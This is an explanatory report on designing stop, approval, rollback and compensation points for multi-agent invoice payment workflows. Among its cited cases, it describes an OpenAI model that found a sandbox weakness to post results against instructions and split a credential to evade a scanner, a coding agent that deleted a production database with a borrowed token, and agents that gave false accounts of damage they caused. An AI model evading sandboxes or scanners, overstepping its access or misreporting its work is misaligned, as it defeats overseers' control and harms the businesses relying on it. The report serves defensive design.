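An instruction such as "stop all payments" enters a model's context as text, alongside its task, earlier instructions and any documents it has read. The payment agent may finish the current batch first, or lose track of the instruction later in a long run. A stop enforced outside the agent doesn't depend on how the model interprets the instruction. If the payment tool holds the bank credentials and refuses every transfer while a stop flag is set, no money leaves even if the agent misunderstands the instruction.

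The call that pauses a workflow must also be outside any code that can suppress it. LangGraph pauses a step by raising an error, which it then catches itself. If a developer has wrapped the call in code that catches all errors, the error never reaches LangGraph and the step doesn't pause.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows how a written limit can fail. OpenAI was testing a model built to work alone for very long periods. It told the model to post its results only in Slack, a workplace chat service, but a public benchmark's instructions called for results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment that should have blocked outside access, and then posted the results on GitHub. In another run, a scanner blocked an access credential, so the model split the credential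 in two and reassembled it later.

Both barriers were outside the model, so putting a barrier there isn't enough. The scanner looked for a pattern in the model's text while the model still had the credential. A payment tool avoids that weakness if it never gives the agent the bank credentials and the agent has no other way to reach the bank.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model after such incidents. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better on long runs, and gave users more ways to inspect and control a session. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI restored limited access. Several weeks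 later, in July 2026, it reported that there had been no serious circumvention since.

OpenAI changed the conditions that had caused the failures, tested the changes, and then restarted on a small scale, which is a good order for resuming any workflow. The evidence that the safeguards work is weaker, because OpenAI gives no counts and rated the severity of the missed actions itself. In one case it rated as low severity, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, and only a timeout prevented this.

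Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system can intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

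Paying suppliers probably isn't a high-risk use, but screening job applicants with a similar chain of agents generally would be. A button that stopped only the orchestrator would hardly meet the requirement, because the sub-agents could keep rejecting applicants after someone pressed it.

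## What can be undone after an agent has acted?

A pause stops the payment agent from sending more money, but it doesn't bring back money it has already sent. Suppose nobody phoned the supplier, and the company paid the €48,000 into the new account, which belonged to a forger. A week later, the supplier asks why its invoice is still open. By then the intake agent has changed the supplier's file, the payment agent has sent the money, and the notification agent has announced the payment. Each of these actions needs a different repair.

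### Rollback and compensation

The company can easily roll the supplier's file back to the version from before the change. It can't do that with the payment, because the bank keeps its own records and won't delete a transfer from them. The company can only compensate by asking for the money back. If the request succeeds, the bank statement will show one transfer out and one back.

A rollback affects only the system that saved the earlier state. The checkpoint that lets a paused workflow resume holds only the workflow's own record, so restoring it after the payment would mark the invoice "unpaid" without reversing the payment. The agents might then pay it again. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about emails and bookings, which remain after a program restores an agent's memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found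 a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### Why one transaction seldom covers the chain

Databases avoid half-finished work with transactions, in which either every change takes effect or none does. A transaction across several databases can use two-phase commit:

1. A coordinator asks each database to prepare its change and save enough information to complete or undo it.
2. Each database votes yes or no. After a yes, it can no longer back out on its own.
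3. If all vote yes, the coordinator tells them to commit. Otherwise, it tells them to undo their changes.

The invoice would require the supplier database, the bank and the mail server to all take part. A mail server can't guarantee delivery of a message while keeping the ability to withdraw it. The bank may let the company enter a transfer and release it later, which is similar to preparing, but it doesn't promise that the transfer will succeed on release.

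The method also makes participants wait. After voting yes, the supplier database must keep the file reserved until the coordinator decides, even if the coordinator crashes. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* that long or heavily shared transactions can cause severe slowdowns or cascading rollbacks. A two-day wait for the finance manager would make this a long transaction.

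*Agentic Transaction* (2026) nevertheless defines an agent's whole task as a transaction. It commits only if the result meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates so that no invalid effects remain. That is a sensible goal for files and databases, but compensation cannot erase what a supplier has already read in an email.

### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, wanted to stop long database transactions from holding up short ones. They split a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, T1 to Tn. Each takes effect as soon as it finishes, so other users can work with the data in between. Every step except the last has a compensation, C1 to Cn−1, and the system guarantees one of two outcomes:

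```
T1, T2, ..., Tn                      all steps succeeded
T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1     step j+1 failed
```

The compensations run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. The last step needs no compensation, since no step after it can fail.

```
T1 enter new account ──► T2 pay €48,000 ──┃──► T3 notify supplier
C1 restore old account   C2 request return┃     repeat until sent

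┃
          backward recovery               ┃    forward recovery only
```

If the bank rejects the payment because the account doesn't exist, the saga runs C1 and ends. If the mail server is down at T3, running C2 and C1 would recall a correct payment because an email failed. The workflow should instead keep trying to send the notice, or ask somebody to phone.

After the heavy line, only such forward recovery is possible. The workflow can't rely on C2, because it is a request that somebody else can refuse. Any step that might reveal a reason to cancel should therefore come before T2, and only steps that can safely be repeated should come after it. The call to the supplier should come even before T1, because other workflows can read the new account number as soon as T1 has finished.

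A saga handles a step that fails during the run. In the forger's case every step succeeded, and the error was discovered a week later. The company therefore also needs a compensation for the last step, such as a correction to the notice, and must keep the old account number and the bank's payment reference after the workflow ends.

A recall may fail, and even a successful one doesn't undo all the harm. The receiving bank may need the account holder's consent, which a forger won't give, and the account may be empty. If all €48,000 comes back after ten days, the company has still gone without the money for ten days, the real supplier has waited longer to be paid, and the €960 discount for prompt payment is lost. The forger has also learned that the company pays new accounts without phoning to check.

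### Four classes of action

| Class | Example | What the repair depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing a phone number in the supplier's file | A saved earlier version |
| Reversible for a time | Scheduling a transfer for four o'clock | Somebody noticing before four |
| Compensable at a cost | Paying the wrong supplier, an honest one | The recipient's cooperation, fees and delay |
| Irreversible | Sending a confidential contract to a stranger | Nothing; the company can only limit the harm |

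How reversible an action is depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. The same payment tool can move money between the company's own accounts, which is easy to reverse, or send it to a fraudster. A deleted file can be restored only while a copy exists elsewhere.

In planning theory, according to *POLAR* (2026), an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. This definition suits a planner that describes the world as a list of facts, but the list may omit facts that matter. If it contains only the supplier's file and the bank balance, a refunded payment looks fully reversed, even though the discount has expired in the meantime.

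An irreversible action needs a breakpoint before it happens, because a later objection can't change the result. If a designer can't tell whether an action can be reversed, it is safer to assume that it can't.

### Moving an action to a safer class

A designer can often change the class by changing how the action takes place.

- With delayed execution, an email or a transfer waits in an outbox, and anyone who spots a mistake in time can remove it.
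- A draft leaves the last step to somebody else, as when the payment agent enters a transfer that only the finance manager can release.
- Quarantined deletion hides a file for a set period before erasing it.
- With a staging copy, the agent changes a duplicate, and the original stays as it was until somebody accepts the changes.

Delaying an action helps only if somebody can find the mistake during the delay. Suppose staff noticed 8 of the company's last 20 wrong payments within an hour and 13 by the end of the day. Holding all payments for an hour might have stopped 40% of the wrong ones, and holding them until the end of the day might have stopped 65%. These figures are too high if staff noticed some of the errors only because the payment had gone out, for example when a supplier complained about missing money.

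Delaying an action also doesn't work when the next step needs its result. An agent can't put a hotel's confirmation number into a travel plan before it has booked the hotel. Mohammadi and colleagues' system therefore runs reversible actions, such as refundable bookings, immediately and cancels them in reverse order if the task fails. It holds emails and transfers until the whole task can be settled. The agent receives only an acknowledgement that the call is queued, which the payment agent would have to treat as "not yet paid".

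They tested the design on simulated retail customer service, with a 30% chance of a fault at each tool call. It finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) correctly and without leftover effects, while most of the alternatives finished 0% to 7%. Replaying from a checkpoint did practically as well, with 16 of 30. Holding actions back showed a clearer advantage in a separate email test, where the system sent all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. This protection depends on developers labeling tools correctly, because a payment tool registered as reversible sends the money immediately.

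*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines an outbox with a staging copy and checks the whole task before releasing anything. This can catch violations that no single step reveals, such as a message to the team that summarises a log containing a password-like key. Of 45 workflows that ended in a violation when run normally, checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Cordon also undid local changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, but its rollback covers only local data, so it cannot recall an email that has already gone out.

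Staging can also let the agent find its own mistakes. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 routine commands with hidden destructive effects, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without their staging file system, the agent let the damage happen in ten cases and asked the user in the eleventh. With it, the agent saw a list of changed files after each command and could return to an earlier snapshot. It noticed and undid the damage in eight cases. In the other three, it assumed the damage was part of the job, for example when a deployment script deleted the source folder. Those changes were still in the staging area, where the user could reject them and the agent was not allowed to accept them. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easier to notice than it would be in a large project.

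### Who works out the repair?

When an action has already affected the outside world, the system has to choose and run a compensation. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to teams of agents and relies on a language model for much of this work. It plans the task together with its compensations, records each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning, and uses a dependency graph to undo a whole workflow in order. *POLAR* describes STRATUS, a system for repairing cloud services that assigns this work to a separate undo agent, which keeps a stack of executed actions. Whether those actions are kept or reversed depends on a measure of the fault's severity.

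Perera and colleagues use an ordinary program, rather than the model, to handle failed tool calls. The program records every call with its inputs and result. If a call fails, the program retries it when the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the same thing, and finally reverses the completed actions. Developers can state in a tool's definition which other tool reverses it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". The program takes the confirmation number needed to cancel from the log, then tells the agent what it has undone.

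In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the first two.

| Method | Successful runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successful runs with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Agent with written instructions on recovery | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SagaLLM | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Logged compensation | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

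Three runs are too few to rank the methods, but the stronger model's failures suggest that we shouldn't expect better reasoning to solve the problem. On easier airline customer service tasks, SagaLLM and the logged method both succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 82% for the agent alone. Those runs could also count as successes if the agent declined the task and left no side effects.

SagaLLM's weakness was planning. On a scheduling task with permanently broken machines and no limit on attempts, it made ten new plans and ran about 34,000 needless compensations before giving up. With real payments, each compensation could have incurred a fee and confused a supplier. The comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM, because Perera and colleagues couldn't run its published code and had to rebuild parts of it. Their results for the logged method on one task also differ between two tables, with three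 of three runs succeeding in one and one of three in the other.

Two of their design choices would be dangerous for payments. If the program finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. "Notify supplier" has no compensation because nobody can take the notice back, so the program would treat it as harmless. It should instead class a tool without a compensation as irreversible until somebody shows otherwise. The search for another tool also needs a limit. If the bank's interface refuses a transfer because of a stop, the program should not send the payment through the weekly payment file instead.

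### Faults in the middle of an action

The right repair also depends on when the fault occurred. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran agents through 12 simulated business workflows, such as a bank transfer and a subscription renewal, once normally and once with a fault. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the outside system carried out an action but the confirmation was lost, they recovered in 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovered in about 21% of cases when they simply tried again.

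The commercial models also faced faults at three different moments in four of the workflows:

| Method | Before the change | Halfway through | After the change, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Try again with an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Look at the outside system, then try again | 77% | 26% | 75% |

The keys did little because few of the systems recognised them. When the researchers made the systems in all 12 workflows recognise duplicates, recovery from a lost confirmation rose from 33% to 97%. Keys can't repair a half-finished change, though. The 26% came entirely from one workflow, in which the agent could see that a new service was already running and carry on from there. In another, retrying failed because an interrupted operation had left a lock file behind. A workflow therefore needs a way to check the outside system's state and a permitted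 action that repairs it.

UndoBench doesn't measure how well agents reverse their work. Sah and colleagues left sagas out of the comparison because their agents had no predefined compensations, and they didn't test faults during a compensation.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. Most of the details come from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*.

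The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation. The volume held the live data, and Railway stored the volume's backups inside it, so the agent erased both.

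When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later explanation of an action is weak evidence of what caused it. How the token allowed the deletion matters more to a designer, because a token restricted to domain operations would have stopped the agent whatever its reasons.

More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. It eventually restored the data and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. The deletion of a volume, previously irreversible, can now be reversed during that delay.

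The rescue worked only for that kind of deletion. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer asked for the same help after an accidental deletion inside a database. The person who replied called it a very different scenario, because Railway's safeguard covered the deletion of whole volumes. If an agent has access to both the storage and the database, there needs to be a tested recovery method for each.

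*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends testing rollback before relying on it. A company can test its backups by deleting a copy of its system, including the backups, and trying to rebuild the system from what is left. In this case, this test would have shown where the backups were stored.

### When the repair goes wrong

A compensation can fail like any other action. If the bank can't recall the €48,000, Mohammadi and colleagues' system would mark the payment "unresolved" and report it to an operator. The workflow shouldn't stop there, however. Compensations run in reverse order, so the recall comes before the correction of the supplier's file, and stopping at the failed recall would leave the forger's account number in place for the next invoice. The company should first freeze payments to that account, then run every compensation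 that doesn't depend on the failed one.

The payment agent's authority may also have expired by the time somebody discovers the forgery. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suggests that permission to take an action should include permission to compensate for it if the conditions for the action later turn out not to hold. *Always-On Agents* found no work that measured rollback after an agent's authority had lapsed.

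Other agents may have used the wrong result in the meantime. One may have paid a second invoice to the same account, and another may have included the €48,000 in a monthly report. If every payment and message lists the records it was based on, the company can search for everything that relied on the false account number. Without those references, it has to examine everything that happened that week.

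Restoring the supplier's whole file would also overwrite any correction an agent has made since, so C1 should change only the account number, and only if the file still contains the forger's number. The open problems listed in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* include compensation while other agents are acting.

An agent can also make things worse by inventing a repair. The deletion at PocketOS was an attempted fix. Zhong and colleagues could tell from some reports how an agent reacted to damage it had caused. In 68% of these reports, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In another 11%, it gave a false account of events, in one case with made-up recovery steps. After a failure, an agent should therefore choose only from predefined repairs and escalate if none fits. The repair counts as done only when a program has checked the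 file or the bank has confirmed the return.

### Does undo justify lighter review?

Edits to a staging copy can often be undone, but undoing a payment requires somebody to notice the error in time and the recall to succeed. Suppose the company notices half of its fraudulent payments soon enough, and the bank recovers the money in 60% of those cases. Recalls then save 30% of the loss, which reduces the expected loss on the €48,000 invoice from €240 to €168 at the earlier fraud rate of one in 200. A €30 phone call to the supplier, which stops nine in ten frauds, would still prevent €151 of the remaining expected loss.

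The finance manager might review less carefully if she knows that a recall is possible. If careful review stops 90% of frauds and there is no recall, the expected loss is 10% of €240, or €24. With a recall available, the expected loss is the same if she stops about 86%. If she stops only half, it rises to €84, and the company is worse off than with careful review and no recall.

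## Which breakpoint designs exist, how does each fail, and how do they interfere?

A recall recovers only part of the money paid to a forger, so the invoice workflow needs other breakpoints before and around the payment. The table lists 16 designs, grouped by the seven kinds of breakpoint.

| Design | What it does | When it suits | Who holds authority | On silence | Typical failure | Cheapest remedy |
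|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval: plan gate | Holds all work until somebody accepts the steps and limits | New or expensive tasks | Owner of the task | No work starts | Agents depart from the plan | A program compares each action with the plan's limits |
| Approval: action gate | Holds one tool call | Payments, deletions, messages to outsiders | Person who answers for the loss | Hold, then ask a deputy | Reviewer approves without looking | Show the consequence and what has changed |
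| Approval: staged batch | Collects changes for a single release | Many small changes that can wait | Owner of the real files or account | Nothing leaves the staging area | An agent reaches the same effect by another route | Close the other routes |
| Approval: standing permission | Approves a narrow type of action in advance | Identical, recurring actions | Person who granted it | The permission expires | It covers cases nobody foresaw | Fix the recipient, amount and end date |
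| Challenge: required reply | Attaches a question that the author must answer | A doubt about one entry | Agent that receives the work | The question becomes a veto before the next irreversible step | The author replies "noted" | Demand a source with every answer |
| Challenge: return for revision | Sends work back to its author | Faults the author can correct | Agent assigned to that check | The work goes to a person | The same fault comes back | Limit the returns |
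| Challenge: veto | Forbids an action until evidence arrives | Breach of a written rule | Owner of the rule | The veto stands | The critic objects to everything | Test the critic on sound cases too |
| Pause: paused run | Saves one workflow's state and starts no new steps | A fault in a single case | Operator who paused it | It stays paused, with reminders | Resuming repeats an action | Create an idempotency key before the first attempt |
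| Pause: stop flag | Makes a tool refuse every call | Suspected fraud or a widespread error | Whoever placed the hold | The stop stays in force | Another tool can do the same thing | Keep the credentials in one tool |
| Reversal: rollback | Restores a saved version | Files and databases inside the company | Owner of the data | The saved version remains available | It overwrites later corrections | Restore only the affected entry |
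| Reversal: compensation | Offsets a completed action with a new one | Payments and bookings | Person who answers for the original action | The case stays open, and other repairs go on | An outsider refuses to cooperate | Freeze further damage first |
| Escalation: to another agent | Passes on a task that needs another skill or tool | Unfamiliar languages or formats | Orchestrator | The task goes to a person | Agents pass it back and forth | Count the transfers |
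| Escalation: to a person | Passes up a decision with its evidence and options | Missing authority or high stakes | Named person and deputy | The next named person receives it | The last person has left the company | Send a harmless test case up the route |
| Timeout: default action | Ends a wait with a fixed action | Questions that may go unanswered | Whoever approved the rule in advance | The default runs | It does what the reviewer would have refused | Hold or refuse anything irreversible |
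| Conflict: threshold vote | Acts only if enough agents agree | Facts with few possible answers | Whoever set the threshold | A missing vote counts as a refusal | Agents share a mistake | Give them different evidence |
| Conflict: version check | Rejects an action that relies on outdated data | Shared files | Program that guards the file | Nothing changes | It misses data that an agent only read | Check every version the agent relied on |

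Most of these remedies change the workflow or add a few lines of ordinary code. Rehman and colleagues likewise found that changing the workflow was the most common solution in 944 problem reports from open-source projects.

### What the older catalogue covers

Russell and colleagues sorted exceptions in business software into five types. Five of the seven kinds of breakpoint fairly closely match one of these types or a response to one.

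| Exception type | Example from the invoice workflow | Nearest breakpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A work item fails | The payment tool crashes | Reversal |
| A deadline expires | The finance manager hasn't answered by Thursday | Timeout |
| A resource is unavailable | No agent on duty reads Portuguese | Escalation |
| A signal arrives from outside | The supplier writes to disown the new account | Pause |
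| Work violates a constraint | The amount differs from the purchase order | Challenge |

There are 15 possible responses for the affected item, depending on whether it has been offered to somebody, assigned or started. There are three options for the rest of the work (continue, remove this case, or remove all cases of the same process) and three for the damage (do nothing, roll back or compensate). These give 135 combinations, not all of which make sense for every type of exception. The code SFF-RCC-COM, for example, means that the system marks a started item as failed, removes the rest of the case and compensates. This is the right response to a forged invoice discovered while the payment is running, because removing the rest of the case also stops the message to the supplier.

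In this scheme, an approval is part of the normal process, so it isn't an exception. Conflict resolution has no real counterpart, because each exception concerns one work item and a conflict involves at least two.

Business software supported little of this range in 2006. Most of the eight products and languages that Russell and colleagues examined could respond to a missed deadline, but none could respond to an unavailable resource.

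Their scheme assumes that a system detects an exception, and its type, as soon as it occurs. This assumption often fails for language-model agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, and in most runs they dropped, delayed, shortened or altered a message between two agents. Among 8,335 failed runs with complete records, 20.7% continued without any immediate sign of trouble. When the message arrived with part of its content missing, the share was 76.2%. The invoice workflow therefore needs a sixth exception type, for a work item that finishes normally but with a wrong result. No handler can respond to this exception until a check detects it, so the designer has to build the check as well as the response.

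Several of the 15 responses also become riskier. Restarting a step can produce a different record, and reassigning it to another agent may achieve nothing if both run on the same model. "Force-complete" marks an item as finished and triggers everything after it, so an agent allowed to use it could bypass any condition in the record.

### Which rule wins?

When two handlers apply to the same type of exception, Russell and colleagues give precedence to the more specific one, so a rule for one task overrides a rule for the whole process. In their example, an order workflow skips a failed credit check on an amount below $100 but restarts a failed check on a larger amount.

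That is convenient for routine work but dangerous for safeguards. Suppose the company holds any payment that fails the account check, and somebody adds an exception for rent so that the office never loses its lease. A forger can then avoid the hold by sending a fake rent invoice. A specific breakpoint rule should always be allowed to tighten a general one, but should loosen it only if the owner of the general rule has agreed.

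The following order covers most collisions. A lower entry never cancels a higher one:

1. a stop that a person has placed;
2. a binding condition or a veto;
3. a repair that has begun;
4. a person's decision, with a refusal ahead of an approval;
5. the default action of a timeout;
6. a retry or another round of revision.

A stop on outgoing payments should still allow repairs that send no money out, such as asking the bank to recall a payment. The order is based on comparing the damage each mistake would do, and no experiment has tested the whole order.

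### Five collisions between breakpoints

Each breakpoint in the following cases works as its designer intended, and the damage comes from their timing.

Suppose a timeout cancels a request in the same second as the approval arrives:

```
15:00:00.1  The timer reads the request: open
15:00:00.2  The approval program reads the request: open
15:00:00.3  The approval program writes "approved"; the payment starts
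15:00:00.4  The timer writes "cancelled"
```

The payment goes out, but the record shows the invoice as cancelled, so another agent may later treat it as unpaid and pay it again. To prevent this, the first recorded decision must win. Both programs may change a request only while it is open, and each must check and update its status in one uninterruptible step. The timer would then find "approved" at 15:00:00.4 and do nothing. The exception is a person's refusal, which can still stop an approved payment that hasn't gone out.

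A retry can also run during a compensation:

```
10:00:00  The payment tool instructs the bank and gets no answer
10:00:30  The workflow assumes a failure and asks for the money back
10:00:35  The bank finds no such payment yet
10:00:40  The retry program, still active, sends the payment again
10:00:45  The workflow records "fully reversed"
```

The company has paid €48,000, but its record shows no payment. Compensation takes precedence over retrying. Before compensating, the workflow cancels all remaining attempts and determines whether the payment went through, did not go through or has an unknown status. It requests a refund only if the bank has a payment to return. If the company still wants to pay, someone must approve a new payment.

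A veto can cause repeated revision if the orchestrator responds to every objection by sending the record back to its author. The checking agent vetoes the payment because nobody has confirmed the account. The orchestrator returns the record to the intake agent, which reads the same email and enters the same number. After several rounds, the intake agent tries the old account number, which removes the reason for the veto, and the payment goes to an account that the supplier may have closed. A veto should therefore take precedence over revision. If the author cannot get the missing evidence, the question should go directly to the owner of the rule, and no new version of the record should lift the veto.

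Escalations flood the approval queue when one cause produces many questions:

1. A large supplier changes its invoice layout, and 70 records fail the amount check.
2. After two failed revisions each, all 70 go to the finance manager.
3. The question about the €48,000 arrives as number 71. At five minutes per question, she reaches it after nearly six hours.
4. Its time limit expires, and it passes to the deputy, who has just received the overflow from the other 70.

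Questions that block an irreversible action should go first, in order of their outside deadlines. The workflow should also combine questions with the same cause, so the finance manager receives one message about the new layout. If the queue is still too long, the company should slow the intake of new invoices rather than shorten the reviews.

Finally, a pause can let other deadlines expire. Suppose the finance manager stops all payments on Wednesday at 11:00 and lifts the stop on Friday at 15:00, three hours after the discount on the €48,000 invoice ends. All the reviewers' timers that ran out during the stop then fire at once, refusing some requests and passing others to the deputy. To prevent this, the stop should suspend reviewers' time limits. Outside deadlines keep running, but they never justify paying during a stop. The orchestrator should list them when the stop begins so that somebody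 can ask the supplier for more time.

### The invoice specification

*FLARE* (2026), which proposes a way to test multi-agent systems, notes that agent definitions are usually spread across prompts, code comments and configuration files. A tester then has nothing to compare an agent's behaviour with. The company should therefore write all its breakpoints in one document. The document below is an original example. It builds on the earlier handoff record and time limits, and states all eight parts for each of six breakpoints.

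```
1  FAULTY RECORD (return for revision)
   Trigger    An entry differs from the invoice or purchase order
   Authority  Checking agent; after two returns, purchasing
   Stops      This invoice; other invoices continue
   Shows      The entry, its source and the requirement it fails
   Answers    Corrected entry with source / cannot correct
   Limit      Two returns, 30 minutes each
   Silence    The record goes to purchasing
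   Resumes    At the failed check; the record keeps every version

2  CHANGED ACCOUNT (veto)
   Trigger    A program finds an account that isn't in the file
   Authority  Finance manager or deputy; never an agent
   Stops      All payments to the account, the supplier notice and
              the change to the file; other payments continue
   Shows      Old and new account, the email, the amount, the phone
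              number to call, and what nobody has checked
   Answers    Confirmed (who called, when, which number) / rejected /
              colleague named to make the call
   Limit      Manager alone until Thursday 10:00, then manager and
              deputy until Thursday 15:00
   Silence    Hold; ask both again every working morning; after two
              working days, ask the managing director to name someone
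   Resumes    At the account check; the record keeps the evidence

3  PAYMENT RELEASE (approval gate)
   Trigger    Payments to one account exceed €20,000 in a week, or
              the account is new
   Authority  Finance manager or deputy
   Stops      The transfer and the supplier notice
   Shows      Recipient, full account number, amount, open conditions
   Answers    Release / release once a stated condition is met /
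              refuse this payment / refuse this account
   Limit      One working day, or the outside deadline if earlier
   Silence    Hold and ask the deputy
   Resumes    The tool compares the values with those approved,
              rereads all conditions and stops, then pays once

4  STOP ALL PAYMENTS (pause)
   Trigger    Finance manager, deputy or IT administrator places a hold
   Authority  Whoever placed it; several holds can exist at once
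   Stops      All transfers and notices; reading and checking continue
   Shows      Payments already started, and coming outside deadlines
   Answers    Keep / lift
   Limit      Review after four working hours
   Silence    The hold stays, and the reminder goes to the deputy too
   Resumes    One payment first, then small groups; the record keeps
              who stopped payments and why

5  NO ANSWER FROM THE BANK (timeout)
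   Trigger    No confirmation within 30 seconds
   Authority  Payment tool for enquiries; finance manager after that
   Stops      Further attempts to pay this invoice
   Shows      The payment's key, the time and the bank's replies
   Answers    Paid / not paid / unknown
   Limit      Three enquiries in 15 minutes
   Silence    Mark the payment "unknown" and ask the finance manager
   Resumes    With the same key, and only if the bank recognises
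              duplicates; the record keeps every attempt

6  WRONG PAYMENT (reversal)
   Trigger    The supplier reports missing money, or somebody rejects
              an account after a payment
   Authority  Any agent may freeze the account; the finance manager
              or deputy decides on the recall
   Stops      Payments to the account and all retries
   Shows      Bank reference, evidence for the account, and everything
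              that relied on it
   Answers    Recall / keep the payment
   Limit      One hour for the manager, one more for the deputy
   Silence    The payment tool asks the bank for a recall
   Resumes    Each repair closes on its own evidence; the original
              payment stays in the record
```

In breakpoint 6, the company authorizes the tool in advance to act if nobody answers, because a needless recall usually leads to a fee and an awkward call, while a late one can cost €48,000. In breakpoint 3, the limit applies to each account's weekly total, so splitting a payment into three doesn't avoid approval.

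### Three cases

In the first case, the finance manager is away without having told anyone.

| Time | What happens | The €48,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:10 | A program finds the new account, and breakpoint 2 sends the question | On hold |
| Thursday 10:00 | The deputy receives the question too | On hold |
| Thursday 13:30 | The deputy phones the supplier, which confirms the account | Waiting for release |
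| Thursday 13:40 | She releases the payment at breakpoint 3 | Sent, with its key |
| Thursday 13:41 | The bank confirms, and the supplier receives the notice | Paid |
| Thursday 16:00 | The finance manager approves from the airport | Paid; her answer goes into the record |

If the deputy had been away too, the hold would have lasted past Friday, and the company would have lost the €960 discount.

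In the second case, the checking agent objects twice. The intake agent has entered €84,000 instead of €48,000, so breakpoint 1 returns the record with the invoice page, and the corrected version passes. Later, the deputy reports that the supplier has confirmed the new account. The checking agent checks the phone number she called against the signed contract and finds that the number came from the email instead. Her answer doesn't meet the condition, so the veto stands, and the payment tool would refuse a release. She then calls the number in the contract and learns that the supplier never changed banks. She rejects the new account, which blocks it for every invoice, and the €48,000 goes to the account on file after the usual release.

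In the third case, every breakpoint works as specified, but the company still pays a forger because the specification has a gap. The forger writes to the company with a new phone number for the supplier, and the intake agent updates the file. A month later, the forger sends the new account details. The number in the contract no longer works, so the deputy calls the one in the file, and the forger confirms the account.

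A week later the real supplier asks for its money, which triggers breakpoint 6. An agent freezes the account at once, and the finance manager orders the recall. The workflow restores the old account and phone numbers, corrects the notice, and lists every payment and report that relied on either false entry. These repairs continue even if the bank can't recover the money. The supplier is still owed €48,000, so the finance manager approves a second payment with a new key, "invoice 2291, payment 2". The company then adds changed phone numbers to the trigger of breakpoint 2. It could have found this gap with little effort by tracing a few attacks on paper before the first run.

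### Testing with injected faults

Some gaps appear only when the software runs. In fault injection, a tester deliberately causes a fault and watches how the system responds. The company can connect the workflow to a simulated bank and a test clock, so that the test reaches Thursday at 15:00 in seconds and no real money moves.

| Fault | How to inject it | The workflow passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Send the questions to mailboxes that never answer | The payment stays on hold, and the managing director receives the question |
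| Wrong output | Change one digit of the account number in a handoff; in another run, delete the line "not checked" | The payment tool refuses and names the faulty entry |
| Contradictory answers | Release the payment as the deputy, then refuse it as the finance manager before the transfer starts | No money leaves, and the record contains both answers |
| Duplicate messages | Deliver one approval three times; in another run, lose the bank's confirmation so that the tool tries again | The imitation bank shows one transfer |

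Missing responses do a lot of damage but are usually easy to detect. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,350 combinations of tasks and conditions, in which tools failed permanently, briefly or intermittently. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its score than one with 20 billion, but the software around the model made a difference. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, when the message carrying evidence to the next agent never arrived, no failure was silent.

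A workflow's recovery from lost data depends on whether it can check the source again. Zhou and colleagues removed a tool's answer in 110 runs of website administration tasks. The agent later received another table of data in 82 of those runs, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. All 28 runs in which it received no other table failed. A check for missing evidence should therefore come while the agent still has access to the source.

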